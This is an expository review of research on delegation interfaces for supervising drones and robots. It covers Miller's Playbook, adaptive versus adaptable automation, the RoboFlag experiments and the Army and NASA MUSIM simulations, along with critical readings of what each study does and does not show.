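The designers expected Playbook to improve performance and keep people more involved, but in 2002 they did not yet have a simulation rich enough to test this with users. *Delegation Architectures* still described the work as a proof of concept without rigorous trials, although experiments with simpler Playbook-like interfaces had begun in RoboFlag, a simulated robot game. Miller based his case largely on the long record of delegation between people, which he acknowledged included failures. He wrote that, as anyone who has worked with a poorly trained subordinate knows, delegating a task can create more work than it saves.

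## Competency, workload and unpredictability: the trade-off in delegation

A supervisor saves work by leaving decisions to a subordinate, but then can't be sure in advance what the subordinate will decide. In 2007, Miller and Parasuraman described this as a trade-off among competency, workload and unpredictability. Competency means how well the person and the automation together handle the situations that arise on the job. Unpredictability is relative to the person, because software that always makes the same choice from the same data can still surprise an operator who cannot see the data or follow the reasoning.

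The argument runs as follows:

1. Doing a job well in changing conditions takes decisions, such as which aircraft to send and how to route it around weather. For a given competency, either the person or the automation has to make them.
2. Each decision that the person makes or checks takes attention.
3. To save that attention, the person must let the automation make some decisions unchecked. Miller's *Delegation and transparency* (2014) draws the consequence that in most circumstances people cannot know everything the automation is doing, and why, if it is to save them any mental effort.
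4. A person who does not follow a decision cannot fully predict its result.

Suppose an operator needs photographs of three bridges by noon. Choosing the aircraft, the order and the route personally takes work but leaves few surprises. Leaving all three choices to software takes almost no work, but when the aircraft turns east, the operator may not know whether it is avoiding a storm or has a fault. A system that always sent the same aircraft along the same route would be easy to use and predictable, but less competent, because it would fail if a storm blocked the route.

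The fourth step matters only for results that the person cares about. Nobody supervising a drone tries to predict its flap settings, so software can adjust them continually without surprising anyone.

### What improves the trade-off

Many choices in delegation only trade workload against unpredictability. Adding a waypoint, asking to approve the plan or commanding one leg at a time gives the operator more work but fewer surprises. Pressing "Finish Plan" after five selections gives the operator less work but more surprises. A real improvement reduces workload or unpredictability without increasing the other or reducing competency.

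A shared vocabulary can reduce the operator's workload because the name of a play replaces many separate instructions. Feedback can also reduce it by alerting the operator to departures from the plan and leaving out routine detail.

Designers can also be selective about which decisions they automate. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Of the other three, one ranked the pairings, one gave the best three and one recommended a single pairing. When the advice was right, these three aids improved accuracy more than the list did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three but not with the list. Accuracy fell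 more with aids that were right 80% of the time than with aids that were right 60% of the time, as automation complacency would predict. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information, but automating decisions only moderately unless the automation is almost perfectly reliable.

Automation can become more accurate without becoming less predictable. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied the two properties in software that adapted its interface to the user. Users were more satisfied when either one increased, and greater accuracy also improved their performance. The finding may not apply to drones, because a wrong attack plan is far more serious than a wrong menu suggestion.

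### Adaptive and adaptable automation

With adaptable automation the person decides when to use it, and with adaptive automation the system does, for example by taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo place adaptive and adaptable systems on opposite sides of the trade-off between workload and unpredictability. An adaptive system spares the operator from deciding what to automate, but it may act when the operator does not expect it. An adaptable system should cause fewer surprises, but the operator has to make that decision, perhaps at the busiest moment of the mission. If the decision takes too much effort, it cancels the benefit of delegating.

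An adaptive system also needs a signal to act on. It can respond to events, such as an incoming attack, but designers have to anticipate those events, and the event alone does not show whether the operator needs help. It can measure the operator's performance, but a decline may take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show up. Heart rate and other bodily signals change faster, but as of 2007 nobody had reliably shown that measuring them would work in rough field conditions. A system can also rely on a model of when operators usually struggle, or combine several methods.

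Military aviation had already tried adaptive automation on a large scale. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) traces a line of "associate" systems that began with the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate in the 1980s. The work grew to more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries and cost $240 million by the paper's conservative estimate. The software inferred what a pilot was trying to do, mainly from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. It then rearranged the displays, suggested actions or, with permission, operated some of the aircraft's systems.

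In most of these programmes, pilots distrusted the software. Designers usually responded by letting pilots authorise particular behaviours before take-off. The Army's helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, also let pilots correct it in flight. A pilot could in effect tell it that he did not intend to attack and that it should stop helping him do so. Miller worked on most of these programmes, and the early paper on associates "that know who's the boss" suggests that they influenced Playbook.

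Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed a similar compromise for drones. At first, an adaptive system would either ask before taking over a task or announce that it was about to and let the operator refuse. It would act without permission only in specified emergencies, such as a threat to the crew.

### An experiment with adaptive automation

Parasuraman helped develop Playbook, but he also tested the rival approach. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 young adults run simulated reconnaissance missions of five minutes each. Participants did four jobs at once:

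- identify 20 targets detected by an unmanned aircraft, with six seconds for each
- respond to seven stops by an unmanned ground vehicle, and send it around any obstacle it could not cross
- acknowledge their own call sign on the radio and answer questions about the situation
- press the space bar whenever a unit's icon moved on the map

The last job tested whether participants kept track of the wider situation, which was hard. In a preliminary experiment without automation, people noticed about 35% of the moves that happened while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing alert from the ground vehicle.

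The main experiment compared three conditions. In the manual condition, participants had no help. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. Each participant completed four missions in each condition, two with easy radio traffic and two with hard.

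| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed, second half of mission | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both beat manual work on all three measures. Adaptive automation also beat static automation on icon moves and workload, and participants acknowledged more of their call signs with it. The two did not differ significantly on the situation questions.

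These effects are large, but it is hard to attribute the difference between static and adaptive automation to adaptation. With hard radio traffic, the adaptive rule switched the aid on for everyone, and it withheld the aid in only four of all 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same aid at the same point as in the static condition, after the same kind of announcement. Parasuraman and colleagues emphasise that the adaptive system responded to individual differences, but they got the same statistical results when they excluded the participants who had gone without the aid. Something other than adaptation must explain most of the gap, and the experiment does not show what it is.

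The experiment also barely tested unpredictability, the drawback that worries critics of adaptive automation. Participants had little chance to experience it because the aid came on at most once per mission, always halfway through, and then stayed on. No condition let them switch the aid on themselves, so the results cannot show whether adaptive automation works better than adaptable automation.

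An older experiment, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise, compared conditions that differed more. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) gave military air traffic controllers an aid for planning aircraft descents. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. This supports adapting automation to the amount of traffic, but it too doesn't show how adaptive automation compares with adaptable automation.

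### Miller's delegation space

The distinction between adaptive and adaptable automation concerns who decides, but it doesn't specify how much the person hands over. In 2005, Miller proposed describing this with three dimensions, which together make up a "delegation space". His example is an assistant who books travel:

- Level of abstraction is how broad a task the person hands over. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" is more abstract than an instruction to book a non-stop flight through a particular website.
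- Level of aggregation is how many resources come with the task. An assistant who can spend $5,000 controls more than one who must ask before spending over $100.
- Level of authority is how independently the subordinate can act. One assistant hands over a finished itinerary with tickets, while another has to submit each booking for approval.

An instruction has four parts: a task, a level of authority over the task, a set of resources, and a separate level of authority over the resources. Miller defined seven levels of authority.

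| Level | What the automation may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | Nothing further |
| Inform | Plan and act, then report | Receives the report but cannot override |
| Override | Plan and act unless the person intervenes | Watches and steps in if necessary |
| Approval | Plan, then act once the person agrees | Approves or rejects the plan |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan | Chooses the plan and who carries it out |
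| Monitor | Comment on what the person is doing | Plans and acts |
| None | Nothing | Does the whole task |

The levels resemble Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but a supervisor can assign a different level to each part of a task. Miller illustrates this with "Overfly", the play that sends an aircraft to photograph a target. He gives the software Approval authority for "Achieve Airborne", Full authority for "Fly to Target", Recommend authority for "Photograph Target" and Inform authority for "Destage", the final stage.

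When the operator calls this version of the play, the software proposes how to launch an aircraft and waits for the operator to agree. It then launches the aircraft, chooses a route and flies it without further contact. At the target, it suggests which pictures to take. The operator decides which ones to take, and either takes them or tells the software to. The software then carries out the final stage and reports afterwards.

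Limits on resources can interrupt this sequence. In another of Miller's examples, the software can use a company's own drone freely but must request permission before using the battalion's. If only the battalion's drone were available, the operator would get a request even after granting Full authority for "Achieve Airborne".

Policy or equipment determines some levels of authority. If the rules of engagement require a person to approve every weapon release, the software can have no more than Approval authority for that task. If the operator cannot inspect individual flight-control commands, the software must have Full or Inform authority over them. Override can also be impractical because the operator may intervene too late or make the system unstable.

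This version of Overfly reserves the operator's attention for the launch and the pictures, at the risk that the route will surprise them. But setting it up could also be a burden, because four subtasks with seven possible levels each allow 2,401 combinations, even before the operator considers resources. Sensible defaults would spare the operator most of these choices. Earlier versions of Playbook had largely kept authority constant, and Miller presented no test of whether operators could manage the extra choices.

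### The objection from interdependence

Setting authority for each subtask works best when the subtasks can be separated. In Overfly they overlap, because the route affects the camera's angle on the target. An operator who chooses the pictures therefore depends on a route that the software chose and did not report.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object to levels of autonomy because these levels leave out this kind of dependence. A level describes a machine's independence at a particular task, so it changes with how broadly someone defines the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in a DARPA road race were fully autonomous on the course, but could not have bought groceries.

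A higher number on the usual automation scale does not always mean that the machine has more power. A computer that only offers options ranks below one that selects an option, but it may already have determined the outcome if it filters the options and the person has no other way to find out what they are.

The objection bears most directly on delegation when a change in one party's job alters the other's. Suppose a computer lists options and selects one only when asked, and designers then let it select without being asked. On the scale, it is now more autonomous. But the person may no longer see the options, and so may lose a chance to steer the choice and some of the information needed to judge it. Johnson and colleagues argue that designers will miss this loss if they treat the change as a simple transfer of work from person to machine.

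Johnson and colleagues also describe "soft interdependence", their term for help that a task does not strictly require. For example, one team member might mention that they are running late or that it has started to rain. The researchers observed that this kind of help distinguishes great teams from good ones.

Their alternative, coactive design, starts with a list of what each party needs from the other at every step. Before approving an action, for instance, a person may need the computer's reasoning and level of confidence, while the computer needs the approval and any limits on how it should act. The article develops the approach through examples but does not test whether the resulting designs work better.

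### How delegation affects trust

Defenders of delegation can accept much of this objection. Miller and Parasuraman had already replaced the single scale with patterns of roles and permissions for particular tasks. Their shared task model also records some dependencies, such as which task must come first. In Overfly, the operator could specify an approach from the north or require approval of the route. But these remedies work only if the operator or the designer realises that the route affects the pictures.

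Delegation can also help the two sides decide what to tell each other. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates. The anaesthetist reviews their initial plans and then hears periodic updates, but a significant departure from a plan justifies an interruption. Both sides know the plan, so they can recognise a departure from it.

Miller thinks plays affect trust for the same reason. Calling a play creates a kind of contract, in which a subordinate who stays within the instructions will not be blamed for the result. If something goes wrong, the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate received the instruction, understood it the same way and could carry it out. Over time, the supervisor learns which subordinates to rely on for which tasks. The aim is accurate trust, which can mean trusting a subordinate less.

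Strangers often have to guess whether another person shares their goals, whereas a subordinate's role includes following the supervisor's instructions. Miller added in 2014 that machines had never, "to date at least", pretended to comply with a supervisor while pursuing other ends. His account is an argument and includes no measurements of trust.

The contract does not fully answer Johnson and colleagues. Miller writes that a subordinate is not responsible for noticing that an instruction will have bad consequences, though noticing would be helpful. A good teammate often provides this help. Miller does want machines to give some warnings, such as telling the pilot before a play begins that it will run an aircraft down to its minimum fuel, but designers would have to anticipate the need for each warning.

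## The RoboFlag experiments, 2003 to 2010

Miller's case for Playbook rested mainly on how well people delegate to one another. The first measurements of whether plays help a person supervise machines came from a computer game.

### Capture the flag with robots

RoboFlag is a simulation in which two teams of robots play capture the flag. Each team tries to enter the other's territory, take the flag and bring it home while protecting its own flag. In the experiments on plays, one person commanded one team and a script controlled the other.

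Shankar, Jin and colleagues, in *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, describe the controls in version 2.0. Each robot has a limited field of view and can travel 30 metres before it must return to its home zone for fuel. The operator selects a robot and presses a button for the behaviour wanted. The main ones are:

- **Circle Offense** and **Decoy and Attack**, which try to capture the other team's flag
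- **Patrol**, which guards the centre line
- **Guard Position**, which guards an area the operator specifies
- **Chaser**, which looks for the nearest opponents and pursues them
- **Destination**, which sends the robot to a point the operator picks

Destination amounts to manual control, because the operator steers the robot by setting one waypoint after another. Most of the other buttons call plays.

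These plays are much simpler than those in Miller and colleagues' prototype, which had a planner and a deep task hierarchy. A RoboFlag play is a pre-programmed behaviour, and the operator specifies little beyond which robots carry it out and, for some plays, where. The experiments therefore tested what happens when people can choose between ready-made behaviours and manual control. They could not show whether a planner that completes a half-specified plan is useful.

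Even a short list of plays can take effort to use. Version 2.0 displayed its buttons in no particular order. In *Comparing the Usability of RoboFlag Interface Alternatives*, Shankar, Jin and colleagues asked 24 people to rate how easy it was to decide which play to select, from 1 (hard) to 7 (easy). The average rating was 2.75 with the original layout and 6.33 with a new one that grouped the buttons into offence, defence and general commands. People also rated the number of plays as more adequate with the new layout, although the number had not changed.

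Practice may explain part of this improvement, because everyone used the original layout first. The researchers also didn't record game scores, so the ratings don't show that anyone played better. But Parasuraman's group used version 2.0 in its first RoboFlag study, and the screen layout may account for some of the effort its participants put into choosing plays.

### Plays, manual control or both

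*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reported three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size. The experiments mainly measured how often the operator's team succeeded, how long a mission took and how much mental effort the operator reported.

The first experiment varied whether the opponent attacked or defended. When participants could not predict which it would do, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions. An unpredictable opponent is a sensible test of delegation because no single set of orders given at the start suits every game. For example, robots that all guard the home flag do well against an attacker but make no progress against a team that stays at home.

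In the second experiment, which compared different kinds of control, participants performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. With both, an operator can leave most of the team on a routine job and intervene where that job doesn't suit the situation. For example, three robots could patrol the centre line while the operator steers the fourth through a gap that Circle Offense would have missed.

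The evidence of a benefit for situation awareness was weaker. In a 2003 study, Parasuraman, Galster and Miller also varied the opponent's style and asked participants to rate their own awareness. According to Shankar and colleagues, overall awareness did not differ significantly between conditions.

Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006), in *Human control of multiple unmanned vehicles*, tested five interfaces with 12 participants, who completed 75 trials each. Participants were slower with plays alone than with manual control alone, so automating the robots' behaviour did not by itself save time in this game. A fully flexible interface, which offered both plays and manual control, did better, but the gain was only marginally significant and could plausibly be due to chance.

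Plays are probably slower than steering by hand partly because they are brittle. A pre-programmed attack follows its set route and timing even when the operator can see that a robot should wait two seconds or cut a corner. An operator with waypoints can make that correction, but one who has only plays must let the attack continue or replace it with another play.

A 2005 experiment with unequal teams supports this explanation. Its 12 paid participants commanded either more or fewer robots than their opponent, with a flexible or a restricted interface. Team size and interface type both affected how well they did. The experiment also confirmed earlier findings of poorly timed actions, which the researchers linked to brittle automation. Earlier work had found that operators with small teams had more trouble when they could use only automated behaviours, even against opponents of equal strength.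 A small team may have less room for error, since a badly timed action by one robot in a team of four affects a quarter of the force.

### Eight interfaces, with four or eight robots

The third experiment of 2005 tested which kind of choice matters by varying two dimensions of Miller's delegation space, abstraction (how broad a command is) and aggregation (here, how many robots received it). Hiroshi Furukawa, who took part in the study, describes its design in a separate paper, *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*.

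The commands came in three sizes. A waypoint told a robot where to go. A play, such as Circle Offense, gave it a continuing job. A "super-play" combined several plays into an offensive, defensive or mixed strategy and needed more than one robot. The eight interfaces covered these combinations:

| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
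| Waypoints only | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays only | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Super-plays only | Not possible | Restricted | Flexible |
| Choice of all three | Not tested | Not tested | Fully flexible |

With four robots, participants performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones. With eight, Parasuraman and colleagues report, the benefit disappeared.

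Three of the four flexible interfaces let the operator choose only the number of robots. An operator who had plays but no waypoints could send two robots to attack and two to defend, but could not take over from a play that was going wrong. The advantage with four robots is therefore mostly evidence that it helps to divide a team freely. The evidence for combining plays with manual control comes mainly from the second experiment.

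Reported workload followed a different pattern. It was higher with eight robots than with four, and higher when participants had only waypoints than when they had only plays or super-plays. Plays therefore reduced effort, as their designers had argued. But deciding which command to use and which robots to give it to added effort, and the researchers suggested that with eight robots this cancelled the benefit of flexibility.

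Two other explanations are possible. The teams were always the same size, so a participant with eight robots also faced eight opponents, and the whole game became harder to follow. A larger team may also be hurt less by the mistakes of a rigid play, so the gap could have closed because the restricted interfaces became less of a handicap, even if the flexible ones were no harder to use. The reported results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

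### A simulated operator

Furukawa tried to test the workload explanation with a computer model of the operator. The model breaks the job into recognising the situation, deciding what to do and giving the command. It draws the time for each step from a probability distribution and adds up the demands on the operator's sight, hearing, thought, movement and speech. Furukawa ran it 1,000 times for each interface and team size, simulating 60 seconds of play in each run.

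Two assumptions largely determine the outcome. One is how often the operator has to step in and correct the robots. For interfaces that allowed any number of robots, Furukawa set these probabilities:

| Command in use | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 20% | 40% |
| Play | 10% | 20% |
| Super-play | 5% | 10% |

The other assumption is that people take longer to decide when they have more options.

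The model produced higher workload with eight robots, and high workload for the fully flexible interface, especially with eight. Both results broadly matched the participants' ratings. But Furukawa had assumed that eight robots need twice as many corrections and that more options take longer to consider, which made these results almost inevitable. The match shows that the explanation is consistent with the ratings, but does not show that it is correct.

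The model's one clear failure was that it predicted much too little workload for interfaces that commanded all the robots together. Furukawa had assumed that operators with these interfaces would need to intervene less often. The fit improved when he gave them the same probabilities of intervening as operators who could choose the number of robots. Commanding the whole team at once may therefore not reduce the number of corrections it needs. Since he made this change after seeing the mismatch, this explanation would need a test on new data.

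### The cost of switching strategy

Flexibility is useful only if operators change what they are doing, and each change takes time. Psychologists have long found that people respond more slowly when they switch tasks than when they repeat the same one. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman found a similar delay in RoboFlag, where participants took longer when they switched strategies than when they continued with the same one.

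To switch during a game, an operator who has been attacking may have to notice that the opponent is now attacking too, abandon the current plan, decide which robots to bring back, and find the right command. A play can shorten the last step by replacing a series of waypoints with one button, but the operator still has to do the rest.

In 2010, Squire and Parasuraman returned to this problem in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching*, where participants supervised four or eight robots. People were again faster when they repeated an action than when they chose a different one. Switching also took longer when the robots worked at a high level of automation than at a low one. The number of robots did not affect the extra time needed to switch.

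Operators with more automation were slower to change course, which is awkward for delegation because a play should free the operator to think about strategy. They may have been following the robots less closely and needed a moment to work out what the robots were doing before redirecting them. That would resemble the "out of the loop" problem that plays were supposed to reduce, though the switching times alone can't confirm it.

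The team-size result suggests that each switch takes about as long with a large team as with a small one. If so, slower switches are unlikely to explain why the benefit disappeared with eight robots. Operators may have had to switch more often with eight robots, or the cause may have been unrelated to switching.

### Handling robots singly or as a team

In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (2007), Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, who were outside the Playbook group, distinguish two ways to manage several robots. In the sequencing style, the person gives one robot full attention, leaves it to work and moves on to the next. In the playbook style, the person instructs a group of robots, which coordinate to carry out the instruction. The researchers credit Miller with the word "playbook" but use it more loosely, for any management of robots in groups.

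The paper reports four experiments with 80 people in total. Two of them give some evidence about how the two styles differ, although none simply assigned some people to one style and some to the other.

In one experiment, 23 people each guided three robots to a series of goals. They steered some robots directly and gave others only a target area, which those robots reached on their own. The researchers had built a model that predicted how long a team of robots would take if the operator attended to them in turn. In the most complex environment, people finished faster than the model predicted when they steered two or three robots directly.

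The operators had stopped handling the robots in turn. They spread the robots out, guided whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals far from any robot, instead of matching each robot to a goal. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to zone defence, in which each player covers an area rather than a particular opponent. The operators invented the strategy and carried it out by hand, without a play button, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well software plays work. It does suggest that people start to think about the team as a whole when they can't keep up with its members individually, and an interface that accepts only commands to single robots doesn't help them do so.

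In the other experiment, 11 people used three robots to tag three opponents in a maze. Tagging an opponent required two robots at once. From time to time, a game of Tetris interrupted the operator, who couldn't see or command the robots during the interruption.

Two of the conditions differed only in whether the operator could also move the whole team with one command. In both, a robot without orders wandered, followed any opponent it met and tried to free itself if it got stuck. With the team command, the robots were in contact with opponents less often while the operator was directing them, but much more often during the interruptions. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that people spent more of their available time planning, and that their plans worked better when nobody was watching. Delegation is meant to have this effect, but 11 people are too few to measure it precisely.

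Whether people used the team command depended largely on what the robots did after carrying it out. In another condition, the team moved to the chosen point and then stopped. Very few people used this form of the command, which worked while they were paying attention but not while they were playing Tetris. More people used it when the robots went on to wander or follow opponents without waiting for new orders. A play that ends with the vehicles standing still saves the operator some steering, but the operator must be ready with another command when they stop.

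People also need to know when a delegated task has stopped. In another of the four experiments, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while solving sums. When the robot followed waypoints by itself, they were slower to notice that it had stopped than when they steered it by hand. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

### When more detailed control makes results worse

The largest of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments tested how much control people should have inside a play. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to reach three places at the same time or in a set order, and had to cross dangerous ground on the way. The computer had already worked out possible routes, arrival times and costs, with the cost reflecting how much danger a robot faced. Participants tried four displays:

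- a graph of each robot's cost at different arrival times
- a map on which they could change one robot's path, while the computer adjusted the others to keep the timing right
- a plain list of possible arrival times
- bars for the cost to each robot and to the team, which they could drag up or down

The map gave people the most direct control over the robots' movements. They rated it as significantly more work on the NASA-TLX, and it took more mouse clicks. Even so, the plans they made with the map exposed the robots to significantly more risk than plans made with the other displays. The map was faster only when some areas were off limits. Goodrich and colleagues recommend that people who manage a group should often adjust the group's goals, such as its timing or acceptable risk, and leave the individual paths to software.

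This finding counts against the assumption that a flexible interface should let the operator change everything. But the task favoured the computer, because the goal was to minimise danger and the computer had data on how dangerous every path was. By contrast, when the airline pilots planned routes around Texas storms, the software did not account for a risk that a person could see on the map. Detailed control is more valuable when the person has information that the software lacks. Goodrich and colleagues suggest making arrival times, costs and paths available, so that people can use whichever the task requires.

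### Separating flexibility from automation

Most arguments for plays claim both that automation should take over the detailed work and that the person should decide when it does. The RoboFlag experiments are useful because they partly separate these two claims.

The evidence for automation alone is mixed. Plays reduced reported workload compared with waypoints, but participants who had only plays were slower than those who had only manual control. There is better evidence for giving operators both plays and waypoints, which improved performance in the second experiment of 2005 and showed a weaker trend in the same direction in 2006. Plays help partly because operators can choose not to use one when it fits badly.

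This comparison doesn't show why people with both kinds of control did better. They had more commands as well as more say over when to use them, and the extra commands alone could explain their advantage. Separating these effects would require another condition, in which software switched between the same plays and waypoints for the person. If people still did better when they chose for themselves, that would be direct evidence for adaptable automation over adaptive automation.

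The studies also used small samples, mostly of students with little practice and nothing at stake beyond a game. Small samples make it hard to tell a modest benefit from none, which matters for the marginal 2006 result and the benefit that disappeared with eight robots. Experienced operators might choose between plays faster, or might prefer to steer by hand.

Parasuraman, Michael Barnes and Keryl Cosenzo called the 2005 findings preliminary in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. They wrote that much more work was needed to learn whether the benefits would survive high workload and stress. Parasuraman also contributed to a design for a new military delegation interface, which Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) presented in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*. They described the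 concept as only partially validated, on a relatively simple task, and named uneven workload and slow switching between tasks as two problems to look for.

RoboFlag's opponents were unpredictable only in whether they would attack or defend, and the designers had supplied plays for both. Freedy and colleagues planned a more demanding test, in which one person would direct two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to clear a road of bombs before a convoy arrived. An obstacle might block the road, or a vehicle might break down or lose contact with the operator.

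## Army and NASA drone simulations: plays that fit and plays that do not

The next experiments moved plays from a robot game to a drone control station, where operators had to search camera images for vehicles and decide which ones mattered. Researchers also began to study the possible drawbacks of delegation. In 2007 Freedy and colleagues had argued for testing the drawbacks of any new interface as well as its advantages, because many interfaces that seemed beneficial had been tested too little and later caused problems. For plays, an obvious test was a situation that the designers had not written a play for.

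The US Army had developed the simulator, MUSIM (Multiple UAV Simulator). The Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, which shared a site with NASA's Ames Research Center in California, sponsored research on plays. Jay Shively and Lisa Fern ran several of the studies. The operator sees a map on the left half of a large screen and a window for each aircraft's camera on the right. A panel near the bottom holds the menus for weapons and plays.

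### Fewer steps to a strike

In Fern and Shively's first comparison, *A comparison of varying levels of automation on the supervisory control of multiple UASs* (2009), people found and struck targets with three levels of automation. At the lowest level, called "tools", the operator carried out each step separately. At the middle level, a script bundled some of the steps. At the highest level, a play coordinated the aircraft and left the operator only the decision to fire.

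| Level | What the operator did to strike a target | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Arm the laser, point it at the target, send the coordinates to the armed aircraft, switch to that aircraft, arm the missile, fire | 6 |
| Script | Select the "Lase" script, switch aircraft, arm the weapons, fire | 4 |
| Play | Select "Prosecute Target", fire | 2 |

People reacted fastest with plays. They also scored more correct hits on a secondary task and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX.

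The faster strikes are mostly unsurprising, since the play removed four of the six steps in the task the researchers timed. The secondary task results are more informative because they suggest that people had attention to spare once the play handled the routine steps, which is the main practical argument for delegation.

The same group also tried plays on real vehicles. At Fort Ord, California, in April 2009, they used delegation to control a small unmanned helicopter, a ground rover and two simulated aircraft. The helicopter and rover worked together to deliver a load slung beneath the helicopter. In a second trial, at Fort Hunter Liggett in May 2011, a single operator controlled the helicopter, a ScanEagle drone and two simulated aircraft. The trial used plays for scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. In one version of the play for troops under fire, one aircraft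 watches over the soldiers and looks for ways out, a second gives a wider view of the area, and a third drops medical supplies.

These flights showed that one short command could set several different real machines to work. But the 2009 flight was a first proof of concept, and the evidence on whether plays work better than other kinds of control comes from the simulator.

### An event that required manual control

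In *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation* (Shaw, Emfield and colleagues, 2010), participants supervised three aircraft in MUSIM. The experiment varied how broad a command they could give (three levels of delegation) and how busy they were (two levels of task load). Events in both the main task and a secondary task came more often in the busier condition.

Participants also faced an event they had not been warned about, and the higher-level commands did not suit it. They could handle it only by taking manual control. If plays make people passive, the participants with the most powerful plays should have been the slowest to respond.

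They were the fastest, as long as they could also fall back on manual control. People with this combination also did better on the ordinary work at both levels of task load. Shaw and colleagues concluded that Playbook was robust even when the automation was poorly suited to an event.

One plausible reason that plays helped even with events none of them covered is that they kept the other aircraft usefully occupied. An operator steering three drones by hand has to neglect two of them to deal with a surprise on the third, and may hesitate to do so. With plays called for all three, the operator can leave two running while handling the third.

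The result also differs from a RoboFlag study that Squire and Parasuraman reported in the same year, in which people took longer to change what they were doing when the robots worked at a high level of automation. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to treat either finding as a general rule about how quickly people can take over from automation.

### Non-optimal play environments

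*Delegation to Automation* (Miller, Shaw and colleagues, 2011) presents a taxonomy of non-optimal play environments (NOPE), which covers both missing plays and plays that fit poorly.

MUSIM's Surveillance play sends aircraft to circle near fixed points and aims their cameras there, while its Route Recon play covers a fixed road. An operator with only these two plays would have none for escorting a moving convoy. The gap is easy to see because the menu contains nothing about convoys, and a designer can fill it by writing a new play, as the Army's group did for its 2011 flight.

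If the operator is worried about one junction, where a truck might turn off the road, Route Recon will film it only when the camera's sweep happens to pass it. The play starts normally and sends back good pictures of the road, so the operator sees no sign of a problem on the screen. This kind of poor fit is harder to notice and may therefore be more dangerous.

Miller, Shaw and colleagues were interested in four ways that using plays might leave people worse prepared for these situations:

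- Complacency could lead an operator to stop checking what Route Recon is missing, because it has worked well so far.
- Expectation could lead the operator to assume that today's road is like all the earlier ones.
- Loss of training could leave an operator who rarely flies by hand too slow or clumsy to do it when no play fits.
- Automation bias could make the operator choose a play because the menu offers it, when steering one aircraft by hand would work better.

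These would call for different remedies. Practice at manual flying might preserve skill, for example, but would not make anyone check the junction.

People carrying out a play can often adapt when it does not fit the situation. Miller gives the example of a quarterback who cannot get his Hail Mary pass away and runs with the ball instead. He needs no order because he knows the play was meant to gain ground. Software that is given only the steps of Route Recon, and not their purpose, cannot adapt in this way, so the operator has to notice the problem and improvise.

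The 2011 paper reports three experiments that explored some of the conditions in the taxonomy, and Shaw and colleagues' study was probably one of them. Fern and colleagues later cited the paper and the 2009 and 2010 studies as evidence that Playbook improved performance and workload compared with manual control or automation of single aircraft.

### What one surprise can show

The 2010 experiment supports the claim that plays are robust to poor fit, but only in some senses. It is good evidence that access to powerful plays need not slow people down when they have to take over. The advantage depended on manual control being available, so the experiment also supports keeping manual controls in a play-based interface, even if removing them would make it simpler.

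The experiment provides much less evidence about how often people would fail. A researcher can truly surprise each participant only once, because anyone who has met one odd event will be watching for the next. Each person therefore supplies only one observation. In a hypothetical experiment, if 12 operators each met one surprise and all handled it, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% by the usual 95% standard. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 operators without a single failure. An average response time doesn't solve this problem, because a good average can include an occasional very slow response.

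A single event also tests only one kind of poor fit. An event that calls for manual control tests how quickly people switch to it, but not whether they would notice that Route Recon was filming the wrong stretch of road, or whether they would pick an unsuitable play from a crowded menu. The airline pilots who accepted the computer's route between two Texas storms had no sudden event to respond to. They had trouble recognising that a reasonable-looking plan left something out.

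Short experiments can reveal that people check an automated aid too little, as Skitka's did with students. A similar effect could have appeared within one session in the drone simulator, so the fast responses there are some evidence against it. However, a later multi-drone simulation study, which did not use plays, still gives reason for caution. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab reports that more autonomous agents reduced stress and workload and improved performance, but could also lead to complacency.

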